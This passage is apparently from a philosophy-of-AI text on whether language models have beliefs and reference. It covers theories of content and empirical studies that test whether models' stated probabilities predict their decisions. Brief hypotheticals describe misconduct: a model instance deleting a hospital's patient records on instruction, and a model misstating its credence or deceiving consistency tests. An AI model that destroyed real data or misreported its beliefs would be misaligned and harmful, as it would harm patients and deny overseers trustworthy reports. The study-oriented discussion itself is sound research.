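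The limits Chalmers concedes are more relevant to language models than the pure thinker itself. A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and its own thinking, and could suppose that something outside it was causing its thoughts. It could not fully grasp concepts such as red, painful or loud, or bodily actions such as walking and dancing, and it would probably have only a mathematical idea of space. It could not think "that one" about an object in front of it. Chalmers also doubts that it could think about Barack Obama or water, because those thoughts arguably require a causal connection to them. At best it could use a description, such as "the stuff with such-and-such characteristics". A belief that a river has flooded involves water, a place and a particular river, so a pure thinker could have only a limited and abstract version of it.

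Language models differ from pure thinkers because they receive text. Chalmers compares them to a "pure thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language. If a pure thinker/talker reads that Obama is from Hawaii and was president from 2009, it can start to think about Obama, much as people do after reading a newspaper. It still won't fully grasp redness, and Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a well-known philosophical example who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room.

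Experiments on GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, are consistent with this kind of partial understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how Patel and Pavlick gave the model a few examples that matched names of reddish colours to numerical colour codes. The model could then match names to codes for blues. It also learned to give the direction of a 1 in a grid of 0s. After seeing examples for only north and east, it could answer for south and west, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual labels no longer fitted. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how colours and directions relate to one another, which Mary could also know before she had ever seen red.

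Chalmers's argument removes one objection, but he does not claim that language models are thinker/talkers. The argument depends heavily on the idea that text can connect a reader to what the text is about.

### What an internal state is about

Suppose a river floods a town, a newspaper reports it, and somebody pastes the article into a conversation with a language model. The flood causes the report, which supplies the text that puts the network into a certain internal state. Theories of content differ over which of these causes the state represents.

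As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Fred Dretske holds that a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state raise that probability. On Dretske's theory, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can be mistaken afterwards.

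Imagine that the state is active for 95% of texts that report a flood and for 5% of other texts. Newspapers report 90% of floods, and where there is no flood they falsely report one 10% of the time. The probability that the state is active is then:

With a flood: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

Without a flood: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

The state therefore occurs with probability 0.95 when there is a report of a flood and 0.05 when there isn't, a gap of 0.9. It occurs with probability 0.86 when there is a flood and 0.14 when there isn't, a gap of 0.72. The second gap is the first multiplied by 0.8, the difference between the rates of true and false reporting. Because that difference can't exceed 1, the state will track the text at least as well as it tracks floods, as long as floods affect the state only through the text.

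The difference can be much greater in practice because floods are rare. If there is a flood in one case out of a hundred, then when the state is active, the text reports a flood about 70% of the time, but there is a flood only about 6% of the time. Simple correlation therefore supports saying that the model has beliefs about text. By Dretske's strict standard, the state carries information about neither the report nor the flood. If reporting were perfect and the state never misfired, it would carry information about both, and his theory would give no reason to say the state is about the flood rather than the text.

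But the same reasoning would imply that people have beliefs only about their retinal images. When a woman sees a flooded street, light from the water forms an image on her retina, and her brain tracks that image at least as well as it tracks the water. Nobody concludes that she has beliefs only about her retina. Her brain states track the signals in her optic nerve even more closely, just as a state in a network tracks the activations one layer earlier better than it tracks the words. If beliefs were always about whatever they correlated with most closely, they would all be about the step just before them.

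Dretske answers that several routes lead to the same state. The woman might see the water from a window, hear it, or step in it, and the flood is the one distant cause that these have in common. Suppose that three newspapers cover the town, each with the error rates above, that they make their mistakes independently, and that a flood is as likely as not. Suppose also that the state is active exactly when at least two of the three report a flood. It is then active for 97% of floods and 3% of other occasions. It is active 91% of the time when a given newspaper reports a flood and 9% of the time when that newspaper doesn't, so it tracks the flood better than it tracks any single report.

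If different texts lead a language model to the same state, that state does not track any particular string of words, which makes a stronger case that it is about the world. There is some evidence that this happens. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features inside the model responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese. However, different texts can share a source. Suppose three newspapers take their flood reports from one news agency, which reports 90% of floods and wrongly reports a flood on 10% of other occasions. A state that is active whenever the papers report a flood would then track the agency's report perfectly and the floods only imperfectly.

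Even if the newspapers are independent, the model's state tracks whether at least two of them report a flood better than it tracks the flood itself. Dretske also answered this objection, arguing that a creature that can learn can always acquire new signs of the same distant cause, so its state cannot represent any fixed list of signs. A language model can also learn new signs, for instance when a user explains that a red square on a chart means a flooded street. Such signs are all evidence of floods, and it is hard to say what unites them without mentioning floods.

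The remaining alternative is that the state represents that someone has reported a flood. An interpreter can test this with text alone, by giving the model an article about a flood followed by the newspaper's admission that it invented the story. A state that represents reports should stay active, because the text still describes a report of a flood, while a state that represents floods should switch off, and the model should say that the roads are probably open. Stalnaker's appeal to optimal conditions would not separate the two possibilities, because in optimal conditions for a newspaper reader the newspapers are right, so reports and floods always occur together.

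Causal theories focus on the state's causes and effects. Goldstein and Levinstein apply two conditions from Jerry Fodor's 1975 work. A genuine representation must help cause the system's behaviour, and it must do so in patterns that resemble ordinary reasoning. The flood state meets them if it leads the model to advise against driving into town, and the advice changes when researchers switch the state off. These conditions rule out states that merely correlate with floods, but they don't establish whether the advice comes from a belief about the town or about the article.

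Fodor later proposed a test for content in *Psychosemantics* (1987). False reports of floods can activate the state, so we need a reason to say that it represents floods and not "floods or hoaxes". Fodor's reason is that the connection with hoaxes depends on the connection with floods. A hoax works only because people use the word "flood" for real floods, whereas real floods would still activate the state if there were no hoaxes, so the state represents floods. But when we compare floods with texts, the same test implies that the state represents texts. If a trained model stopped responding to texts about floods, floods would no longer affect it, whereas a text about a flood would still activate the state if newspapers stopped reporting floods. The connection with floods therefore depends on the connection with text, and not the other way round. The same argument applies to sight, since the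 floods we see affect us only through our retinas. Anyone who takes it as proof that models have beliefs only about text must explain why people don't have beliefs only about their retinas.

Ruth Millikan's teleological theory explains content by purpose or function. A frog snaps at any small dark moving thing, but snapping helped its ancestors survive only when the thing was food. On a theory like hers, the frog's internal state represents food, because food explains why the mechanism that uses the state exists. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training counts as a selection process of the right sort, since it keeps changes to the weights that improve the model's performance.

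On this theory, what a model's state represents depends heavily on what training selects for. In the first stage, a state that helps to predict how an article about a flood continues is equally useful whether or not the flood took place, so this stage gives the state the function of tracking stories. Reinforcement learning can change this. If people check the model's answers against the facts and reward the true ones, the state survives partly because it tracks floods. If they check the answers against a newspaper instead, the model is rewarded for matching the newspaper. Two models with similar states could therefore represent different things because their developers scored them differently. An auditor relying on this theory would need to know how the developers scored the model as well as what is inside it.

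### Whether models inherit reference from human writers

People also form beliefs through text. People today got their beliefs about Robespierre from books, teachers or films, which go back to documents and people who met him. Philosophers called externalists hold that causal histories of this kind help determine what a word refers to, even when the speaker knows little about the history. Saul Kripke argued for this view about names, and Hilary Putnam about words for natural kinds such as water.

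Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply externalism to language models. In one example, Luke reads an article that says only that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he repeats it. The claim is false, because it was Gödel who proved this, but Luke has still said something about Peano, even though he has never met him and knows nothing true about him. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because it comes from a community that uses it for Peano. A model's training text comes from the same community, so Mandelkern and Linzen think its words may refer in the same way. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* uses Kripke's theory to defend a similar conclusion, and holds that names and kind terms keep their usual reference when a model uses them. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial.

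Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history cannot by itself determine what the word refers to. The presence of H2O when people learned and used "water" doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present on every one of those occasions too. Appealing to experts doesn't easily solve the problem, since even chemists use "water" for different substances on different occasions, depending on how pure a sample they need. Ostertag also points out that Kripke required more than a history, because on his account someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she breaks the chain linking her use of the name to Napoleon.

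The oxygen example applies equally to people, so it does not show that models can't refer. It shows that something besides history must pick out H2O, and human speakers' intentions could have done that long before models existed. It remains open whether each new user of the word also needs an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very slight, since most people have never thought about deferring to their community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have even this. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names join human chains of communication, but holds that the model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

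*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models lack them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman, Sita, who sees a cricket bat caught in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her listeners can see the cricket bat and could interpret her sentence as true. What she meant by "bat" depends on her intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could mean anything under some possible convention, and a speaker's beliefs and intentions determine which convention applies to her words. The speaker doesn't have to plan this consciously. It would be enough for Sita to have a concept of the animal that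 normally leads her to say "bat".

In their view, a language model has nothing that plays this role. Software first splits text into tokens, which need not match units of meaning. Each token has one vector (a list of numbers), so "bat" gets the same vector in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Training then rewards the model for predicting tokens. They conclude that any implicit beliefs the model may have are about which tokens tend to occur together.

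Part of this case rests on an incomplete account of how the models work. The vector for "bat" is the same in both contexts when it enters the network, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates it using the surrounding words, so the later vectors can differ between the cave and the cricket match. A model could therefore contain something much like Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still object that any set of vectors can be interpreted in many ways, but so can patterns of activity in Sita's brain.

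Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain reference without appealing to intentions. In a 2021 book they argue that philosophers built theories of reference for humans and should remove the features that apply only to humans before applying the theories to AI. They propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad. If a model has one vector for the name, and a famous boxer is the main source of the information associated with it, then on this proposal the model is talking about the boxer even when it tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. But if the model's later vectors separate the boxer from the customer, it has two bodies of information with two sources. A deeper worry is that most effects don't represent their causes, so Cappelen and Dever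 still need a theory of content to explain why a pattern in the network counts as information about a man.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's answers seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced them. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can gain knowledge from it. For example, a reader who asks about flying mammals takes "bat" in the reply to mean the animal, since the answer would otherwise be silly. Cappelen and Dever have more recently argued directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject this argument because they deny that a string of meaningless tokens is an answer.

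### Names that no human has used

Even if a model's words inherit their reference, the model need not believe anything. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him, but the photocopier has no beliefs about him. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald examine what they call "bibliotechnism", the view that language models, like photocopiers and libraries, transmit what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. On this view, all the meaning in a model's text must therefore come from human writers.

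Language models write sentences nobody has written before, which is an obvious difficulty for bibliotechnism, but Lederman and Mahowald think the view can cope with it. A program that picked words at random from a library might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, but the sentence would mean no more than marks made by wind in sand. A language model, by contrast, reliably produces text that people can understand because its training text was understandable, and if it had been trained on gibberish it would produce gibberish. Its new sentences can therefore inherit from human writing both their words and whatever joins those words into sentences.

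Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this explanation. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and texts as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on its writing would have the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model can't be responding to meaning. The example is weaker than it looks, because a photocopier would also produce the same pages in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful. They can reply that a photocopier preserves a whole text and a language model doesn't. The disagreement is then about how much a process can change a text before the original writers' meaning is lost.

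Lederman and Mahowald find new names harder to explain. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no human writer had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, since the picture did not exist.

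A defender of bibliotechnism has to find human intentions somewhere else. The people who rated the model's answers in training might supply them, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models trained without such ratings could also do the task. The developers' intentions might give meaning to the model's outputs, as a thermometer maker's intentions give meaning to a reading nobody has thought of. But then the same model would refer if one team built it as a chatbot, and not if another built it to measure how probable sentences are. The user might supply the intention when she asks for a new name. But a random process could in principle produce the same request, and Lederman and Mahowald think the new name would still refer.

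The reader is the last candidate for what gives a model's words their meaning, and in their view the most promising. Cappelen and Dever have proposed that what a system's words mean depends on what an interpreter could learn from them. On this proposal, the marks in the sand mean nothing, because they are too random for anyone to learn from. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like the word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, even though the frog would not be speaking English.

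If models have intentions, there is no puzzle about how the names they invent could refer. People introduce a new name by intending to use it for someone, and the model could have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. An interpretationist can attribute that intention without looking for a special state inside the network. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat new names as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also have some sympathy with the simpler response that most of what a model writes has meaning but its invented names do not refer.

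A single paragraph about Starlight doesn't show whether the model meant Robespierre or was writing a story that began like his life. The rest of the conversation can help distinguish the two. If the model meant Robespierre, it should say when asked that Starlight came from Arras and trained as a lawyer, and it should correct a user who claims that Starlight survived the Revolution. If it gives Starlight a long retirement in Vienna, it was probably writing a story.

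### Twin Earth and narrow content

Putnam supported externalism by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets used the word "water" in the same way, but according to Putnam, people on Earth were talking about H2O and people on Twin Earth about XYZ. Chalmers thinks the same could hold for two thinker/talkers that are physically identical and process the same text. One would refer to H2O and the other to XYZ because they belong to different communities.

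If this is right, nobody could learn everything about a model's beliefs from its weights and activations, even with perfect instruments. Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that developers use the same kind of network for language, images, brain scans and proteins, and that nothing inside it shows which sort of data its vectors encode. An externalist can accept this but deny that it counts against models in particular, since nothing inside a person's head shows whether she lives on Earth or Twin Earth either.

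Many philosophers distinguish two kinds of content to deal with such cases. Wide content depends on the thinker's surroundings, so it differs between Earth and Twin Earth. Narrow content is whatever content two physically identical thinkers share, wherever they are. For "water" it might be roughly "the clear drinkable liquid in the rivers around here". We need narrow content to predict behaviour, because identical systems given the same inputs are disposed to respond in the same way. Whether a belief is true, however, depends on its wide content. If each twin says that water contains hydrogen, the one on Earth is right and the other may be wrong.

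The distinction is useful in auditing models. Suppose two instances of a model have identical text in their context windows, including an instruction to delete files on a server. One is connected to a hospital's server and the other to a testing team's mock-up. Both write that they have deleted the patient records. Their narrow content is the same, so both should go on to act in the same way. But the first instance has a true belief about real records, while the second may have a false belief about records that never existed. An auditor who has tested only the second can reasonably use narrow content to predict what the model would do in the hospital. To say that an instance knew it was destroying patients' records, she also needs to know what it was connected to.

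It is unclear where narrow content comes from in a model. One proposal is that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) apply this to language models. The flood state would get its content from its links with states for rain, rivers, insurance and evacuation. In Chalmers's related account, pure thinkers would grasp mainly the structure of the world outside them, and could form hypotheses about quantities that obey certain laws without knowing what those quantities are like. Baggio and Murphy also take an internalist position, on which meaning depends on what is inside the speaker, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen.

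Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that structure alone doesn't determine meaning. The rule for "and" makes a compound sentence true exactly when both its parts are true. An electrical circuit that switches on exactly when both its inputs are on has the same structure, but it needn't mean anything. The flood state's links are far richer, so fewer familiar subjects would fit them. But richness doesn't fully solve the problem, because we can always match a structure to something else if we allow enough artificial ways of doing it. To exclude artificial matches, we would have to rely on the model's causal links to the world or on Lewis's preference for natural properties.

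### Images, tools and live feedback

The critics' arguments concern models that receive only text. Most leading chatbots now also accept images, and many can search the web, run programs or operate other software. Of these additions, Chalmers considered only images in any detail, and he found that they made less difference than one might expect. The text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that accepted images did about equally well on most standardised exams, such as those for law school.

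Chalmers also raises a puzzle about what images add. A digital picture reaches the network as a sequence of numbers, just as text does, and a good enough model could work equally well from a text file listing the colour of every pixel. It would be odd if the picture gave the model a full concept of red and the list did not. Perhaps neither kind of model has sensory concepts, or perhaps image models have them because pictures play a different role in how they work. Chalmers tentatively favours a third answer, that a text-only model could have sensory concepts too, at least when it processes a picture in text form. If so, a text-only model's grasp of colour is limited by the content of its text rather than by the lack of image input.

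For beliefs about a particular river, the causal route matters more than the format. A photograph of the flooded town gives the model information that no reporter has filtered, although the model probably learned to connect such pictures with the word "flood" from human-written captions. The model can also read a river gauge through a software tool. The reading arrives as text, but this is no more of an obstacle than the woman's view of the street arriving as nerve signals. A newspaper, a camera and a gauge are much less likely to make the same mistake than three newspapers that share a news agency, so Dretske's point about converging routes applies better to a model with these inputs than to one that only reads articles.

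Tools also extend what the model can do. A text-only model can at most advise someone to close a flood barrier. A model that controls the barrier can affect the river directly, and whether closing it was useful depends on the water rather than on any text. This strengthens the case for belief under the use condition. It may also affect the state's function on a teleological theory, if developers train the model on tasks where the score depends on real results. But developers often train agents in simulated environments, and if training preserved a state because it tracked a simulated river, there is less reason to think its function is to track real ones.

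Live feedback lets an interpreter run a sharper version of the invented-story test. According to the article, the town is flooded, but the model checks the gauge and finds a normal level. If the model has a belief about the river, it should become less confident that there is a flood, check another source if it can, and hold off closing the barrier. If it keeps warning of a flood because of the article, though nothing suggests the gauge is faulty, its state is better described as being about the article.

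## Testing whether one belief predicts a model's answers and decisions

If a model really believes that a river is at its normal level, the belief should affect more than one of its answers. The model should give a low figure when asked for the probability of a flood, turn down an even bet on a flood, and leave the flood barrier open. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether current models are consistent in this way. They ask a model many questions about the same case and try to explain all its answers with a single number between 0 and 1, its latent belief. They infer this number from some of the answers and check how well it predicts the rest.

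The method gives interpretationists a score for how well an attribution predicts behaviour. Smolin and Wilder do not claim that interpretationism is true. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The study covers three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the secret werewolves. The model sees what one innocent player could see, and the unknown is whether a particular other player is a werewolf. In the third, the model reads the materials of a social science experiment and judges whether the average result was higher under condition A or condition B.

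The study tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. One prompt asked for a probability, and two asked for a multiple-choice rating of how likely the unknown was. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. One of these left the model to judge what would justify screening. The remaining 12 specified when to say yes, by giving a probability threshold, the payoffs of a bet, or how much worse one possible mistake was than the other.

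These 12 prompts form four matched triplets. Anyone who simply maximizes expected utility should make the same decision on all three prompts in a triplet. The table works through one triplet for two patients, one to whom the model gives a 0.3 chance of disease and one to whom it gives a 0.4 chance.

| Instruction | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | Below the threshold: don't screen | Above the threshold: screen |
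| A bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1: decline | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2: accept |
| A missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm | Not screening costs 0.6, screening 0.7: don't screen | Not screening costs 0.8, screening 0.6: screen |

If a winning bet earns r points, or a missed case is penalised r times as heavily as a false alarm, the matching threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

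### From belief to choice

The penalties in the last row show why a stronger belief should favour screening. For a credence of p, the advantage of screening is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which grows steadily with p. Different penalties would give a different straight line, but a straight line can't change direction, so no set of penalties could justify screening at 20%, refusing at 50% and screening again at 80%. Models also choose somewhat randomly. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the randomness is unrelated to the patient, the chance of choosing screening should still rise with the belief.

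Without some restriction of this kind, a single number could fit any behaviour at all, because its first 16 digits could simply list the 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only a simple relation between the latent belief z and each yes-or-no decision:

log-odds(yes) = α + β × log-odds(z), with β > 0

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each prompt has its own α and β, which together fix a cut-off, the value of z at which the model says yes half the time. β also determines how sharply the model's choices change around that cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 1/3, which is odds of 1 to 2, and β is 3. A z of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, twice the odds at the cut-off. The odds of a yes are then 2³, or 8 to 1, so the model says yes 89% of the time. At a z of 0.2, it says yes 11% of the time. If β were only 0.5, these figures would be 59% and 41%, and the belief would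 predict the choice poorly.

The model's stated probability varies randomly with an average equal to the latent number z, so z is on the scale of a probability. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the answers to a case are independent given z, so anything the answers have in common must come from z.

### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted these relations for each model on about four-fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main score, the concordance index, is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases for which the model's real answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

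Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. The predictions also had an R-squared of about 60% to 90%, meaning that their squared error was lower by that percentage than if they had always guessed the average answer. Less capable models scored much lower. A version with two latent numbers did no better than a version with one. If the decisions had also depended on a second quantity, such as how cautious the model was with a particular kind of patient, we would expect the second number to help.

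These tests let the observer learn in advance how the model responded to each prompt. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted a single rule to two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the third, and then changed framing and domain together. The rule compares the latent belief with the threshold that the instruction implies, so it can be applied to prompts it was not fitted to. The predictions still ranked the most capable models' decisions almost perfectly, with a pooled R-squared of about 0.6 to 0.8, but were much less accurate than before for weaker models. The results were similar when Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from the likelihood answers alone, except that R-squared fell for predictions about Werewolf.

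Transfer is the most impressive of these results. A number could summarise a model's habits on kidney questions without having much to do with belief, but it would be surprising if a rule fitted to those habits also predicted which bets the model would take on a game of Werewolf.

An auditor will rarely have time to ask 16 questions about every case, so it matters how much a single question reveals. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the full latent belief's predictive performance above chance. For example, if chance is 0.50 and the full belief scored 0.90, a score of 0.87 from the stated probability would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. In weak models, the latent belief predicted less, and the stated probability was a significantly worse summary of it.

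A model can have a high concordance score without following its instructions. Each prompt's cut-off is fitted separately, so a model could screen at 60% when instructed to screen at 33.3%, and its decisions would still be predictable. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the fitted cut-offs with the instructed ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's cut-offs were the closest to those instructed and varied little with the framing. Weaker models often had different cut-offs for equivalent instructions, and their cut-offs tended to be higher for a bet than for the same decision in another form. Risk aversion might justify this difference, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational. They suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

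### What fixes the scale of the belief

Interpreters A and B could attribute different credences to the same diagnostic system because neither knew how bad the system considered each mistake. Smolin and Wilder state in plain English how bad each mistake is, and use the probabilities the model states to set the scale of belief. Both steps assume that we already understand the model's words and that it understands ours.

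Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of kidney disease, and recommends screening whenever the prompt makes a missed case more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Two interpreters, A and B, explain this differently. A says that the model's credence is 0.2 and that it uses the weights in the prompt. B says that the model's credence is 0.6 and that it gives missed cases only a sixth of their weight in the prompt. If the prompt makes a missed case r times as bad as a false alarm, A predicts screening when 0.2r is greater than 0.8, and B predicts it when 0.1r is greater than 0.4. Both conditions hold when r is above 4, so we can't tell from the model's decisions who is right.

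B still has to explain why the model said "20%". She could claim that the model means by "20%" what we mean by "60%". But the same model would presumably give the patient an 80% chance of being healthy, and B would have to translate that "80%" as "40%". Percentages would then mean one thing in sentences about illness and another in sentences about health. Lewis's requirement that meanings follow from reasonably simple rules counts heavily against B's translation. A's reading is much more plausible, but it depends on a principle for interpreting language that the experiment assumes.

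The model might instead understand percentages but misstate its credence. Smolin and Wilder's scale can't reveal this directly, because it defines the latent belief by what the model tends to state. The model's decisions can reveal some cases. If a model had a credence of 0.4, stated 0.2 and acted on 0.4, it would screen the patient even when told to screen only at 33.3% or above. The strongest model's cut-offs are close to the instructed ones, which is evidence against such a mismatch but doesn't rule out a model that chooses its decisions to fit its false statements.

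The experiment also provides little evidence about what the models want. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt supplies the goal, so success shows that a model can combine a belief with an instruction. Only the decision without stated costs could reflect the model's own view of how much a missed case matters.

### Decisions that don't match stated beliefs

Several other studies have reported that models don't act on the probabilities they give. Yamin and colleagues, including Wilder, tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated every question five times. The model gave the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined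 to decide.

Their first test checks whether the model's decision reveals anything about the patient that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, and 30 of them are ill. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100, and 16 of those 40 (40%) are ill, compared with 14 of the other 60 (23%). The diagnosed patients are ill more often, so the model's decisions must have used information that its stated 30% left out.

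All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, some only narrowly. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict who was ill when they added the model's decision to its stated probability. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of about 15% for Llama and about 5% or 6% for each of the other models, though the estimates for DeepSeek and minimal-reasoning GPT-5 were too uncertain to rule out zero improvement. They conclude that the strongest models' stated probabilities are imperfect but useful summaries of the information behind their decisions.

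Their second test is whether choices rise with the stated probability. Choices clearly rose in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on the fever cases. The other six results were consistent with choices that stayed level in places. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two tests are the only ones an outside observer can use without assuming anything about a model's utilities. Passing both shows only that the model behaves like some rational agent with the stated belief, and they note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

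In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger mismatches. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their confidence about questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet. A model should bet on an event if its confidence is higher than the market's probability, and against it if its confidence is lower. No model bet on the correct side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

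The models weren't betting at random. They mostly chose the same side whether they were told to maximize their money or its logarithm, with a correlation of about 90%. Nearly all of them could also bet correctly on a fair coin when the market put the probability of heads at 25% or 75%.

The coin test does not rule out the simple explanation that a model bets on whatever it expects to happen. If such a model thinks an event is 70% likely and the market price implies 85%, it should bet against the event but would back it instead. A fair coin would not reveal this confusion, because neither side is more likely. The market price is also evidence, so a sensible forecaster might move her estimate towards it. That could explain smaller bets, but if she moved only part of the way, her estimate would still be below 85% and she should still bet against the event.

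Pal and colleagues also gave models trivia questions and a search tool, telling them that the tool was reliable and that they should use it only when unsure. They separately told models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers the models changed. Models generally searched more, and changed their answers more often, when their confidence was low, but the relation was only moderate. In the search test, it almost disappeared for some combinations of model and confidence measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Better calibration was only weakly associated with more consistent behaviour.

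The choice of models explains part of the disagreement with Smolin and Wilder, since most of the models Pal and colleagues tested were older or smaller than the best ones in the later study. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, was sometimes less consistent than much weaker ones, so capability can't be the whole explanation. The tasks differed too, since Smolin and Wilder's bets stated what the model could win or lose and involved no market price. Their method would also distinguish a model with no steady belief from one with a steady belief and an unusual threshold for betting. In the Metaculus test, either model could appear to bet against a belief.

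Two further studies show why the cut-off matters. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to accept contracts were approximately rational given their stated chances of success. Its analysis allowed models to have any utility that rose with profit. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models how heavily it would penalise wrong answers. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when high penalties made abstaining the better choice. A model with a fixed reluctance to abstain could have good credences and still fail the second test, because it would not be basing its decisions on the penalties in the prompt.

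A confidence rating may also measure something other than credence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence and then decide whether to commit the answer to a user. If the title's conclusion is right, a model's "90% sure" reflects its readiness to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. This is less of a problem for Smolin and Wilder, who ask for the probability of a fact about a patient or a player, not for confidence in the model's own answer.

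### Breaking the rules of probability

Credences are supposed to be consistent with one another. If someone has a credence of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it won't, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bill passes and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it fails. If she bought both, she would spend $1.10 and collect exactly a dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and an agent whose credences allow one is incoherent.

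Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgments were often incoherent and that their errors resembled human ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts, asking for the same set of probabilities first in separate conversations and then in a single one. Separate conversations are the harder test of whether the weights contain a single set of credences, because within one conversation a model can adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones.

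Yamin and colleagues ran a related test of whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose 40% of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 50% chance of disease and non-smokers 20%. For a patient whose smoking status it isn't told, the model should give the weighted average, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32%. The models' estimates were typically much further from such averages than those of a statistical program trained on the real data. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

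Other studies examine how models' beliefs change with evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, new evidence should multiply the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease, and says that a positive test is nine times as likely in someone who has it as in someone who doesn't, a positive result should raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. In an earlier version of *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal and colleagues compared models' new probabilities with the correct update of their old ones and found average differences of up to 30%.

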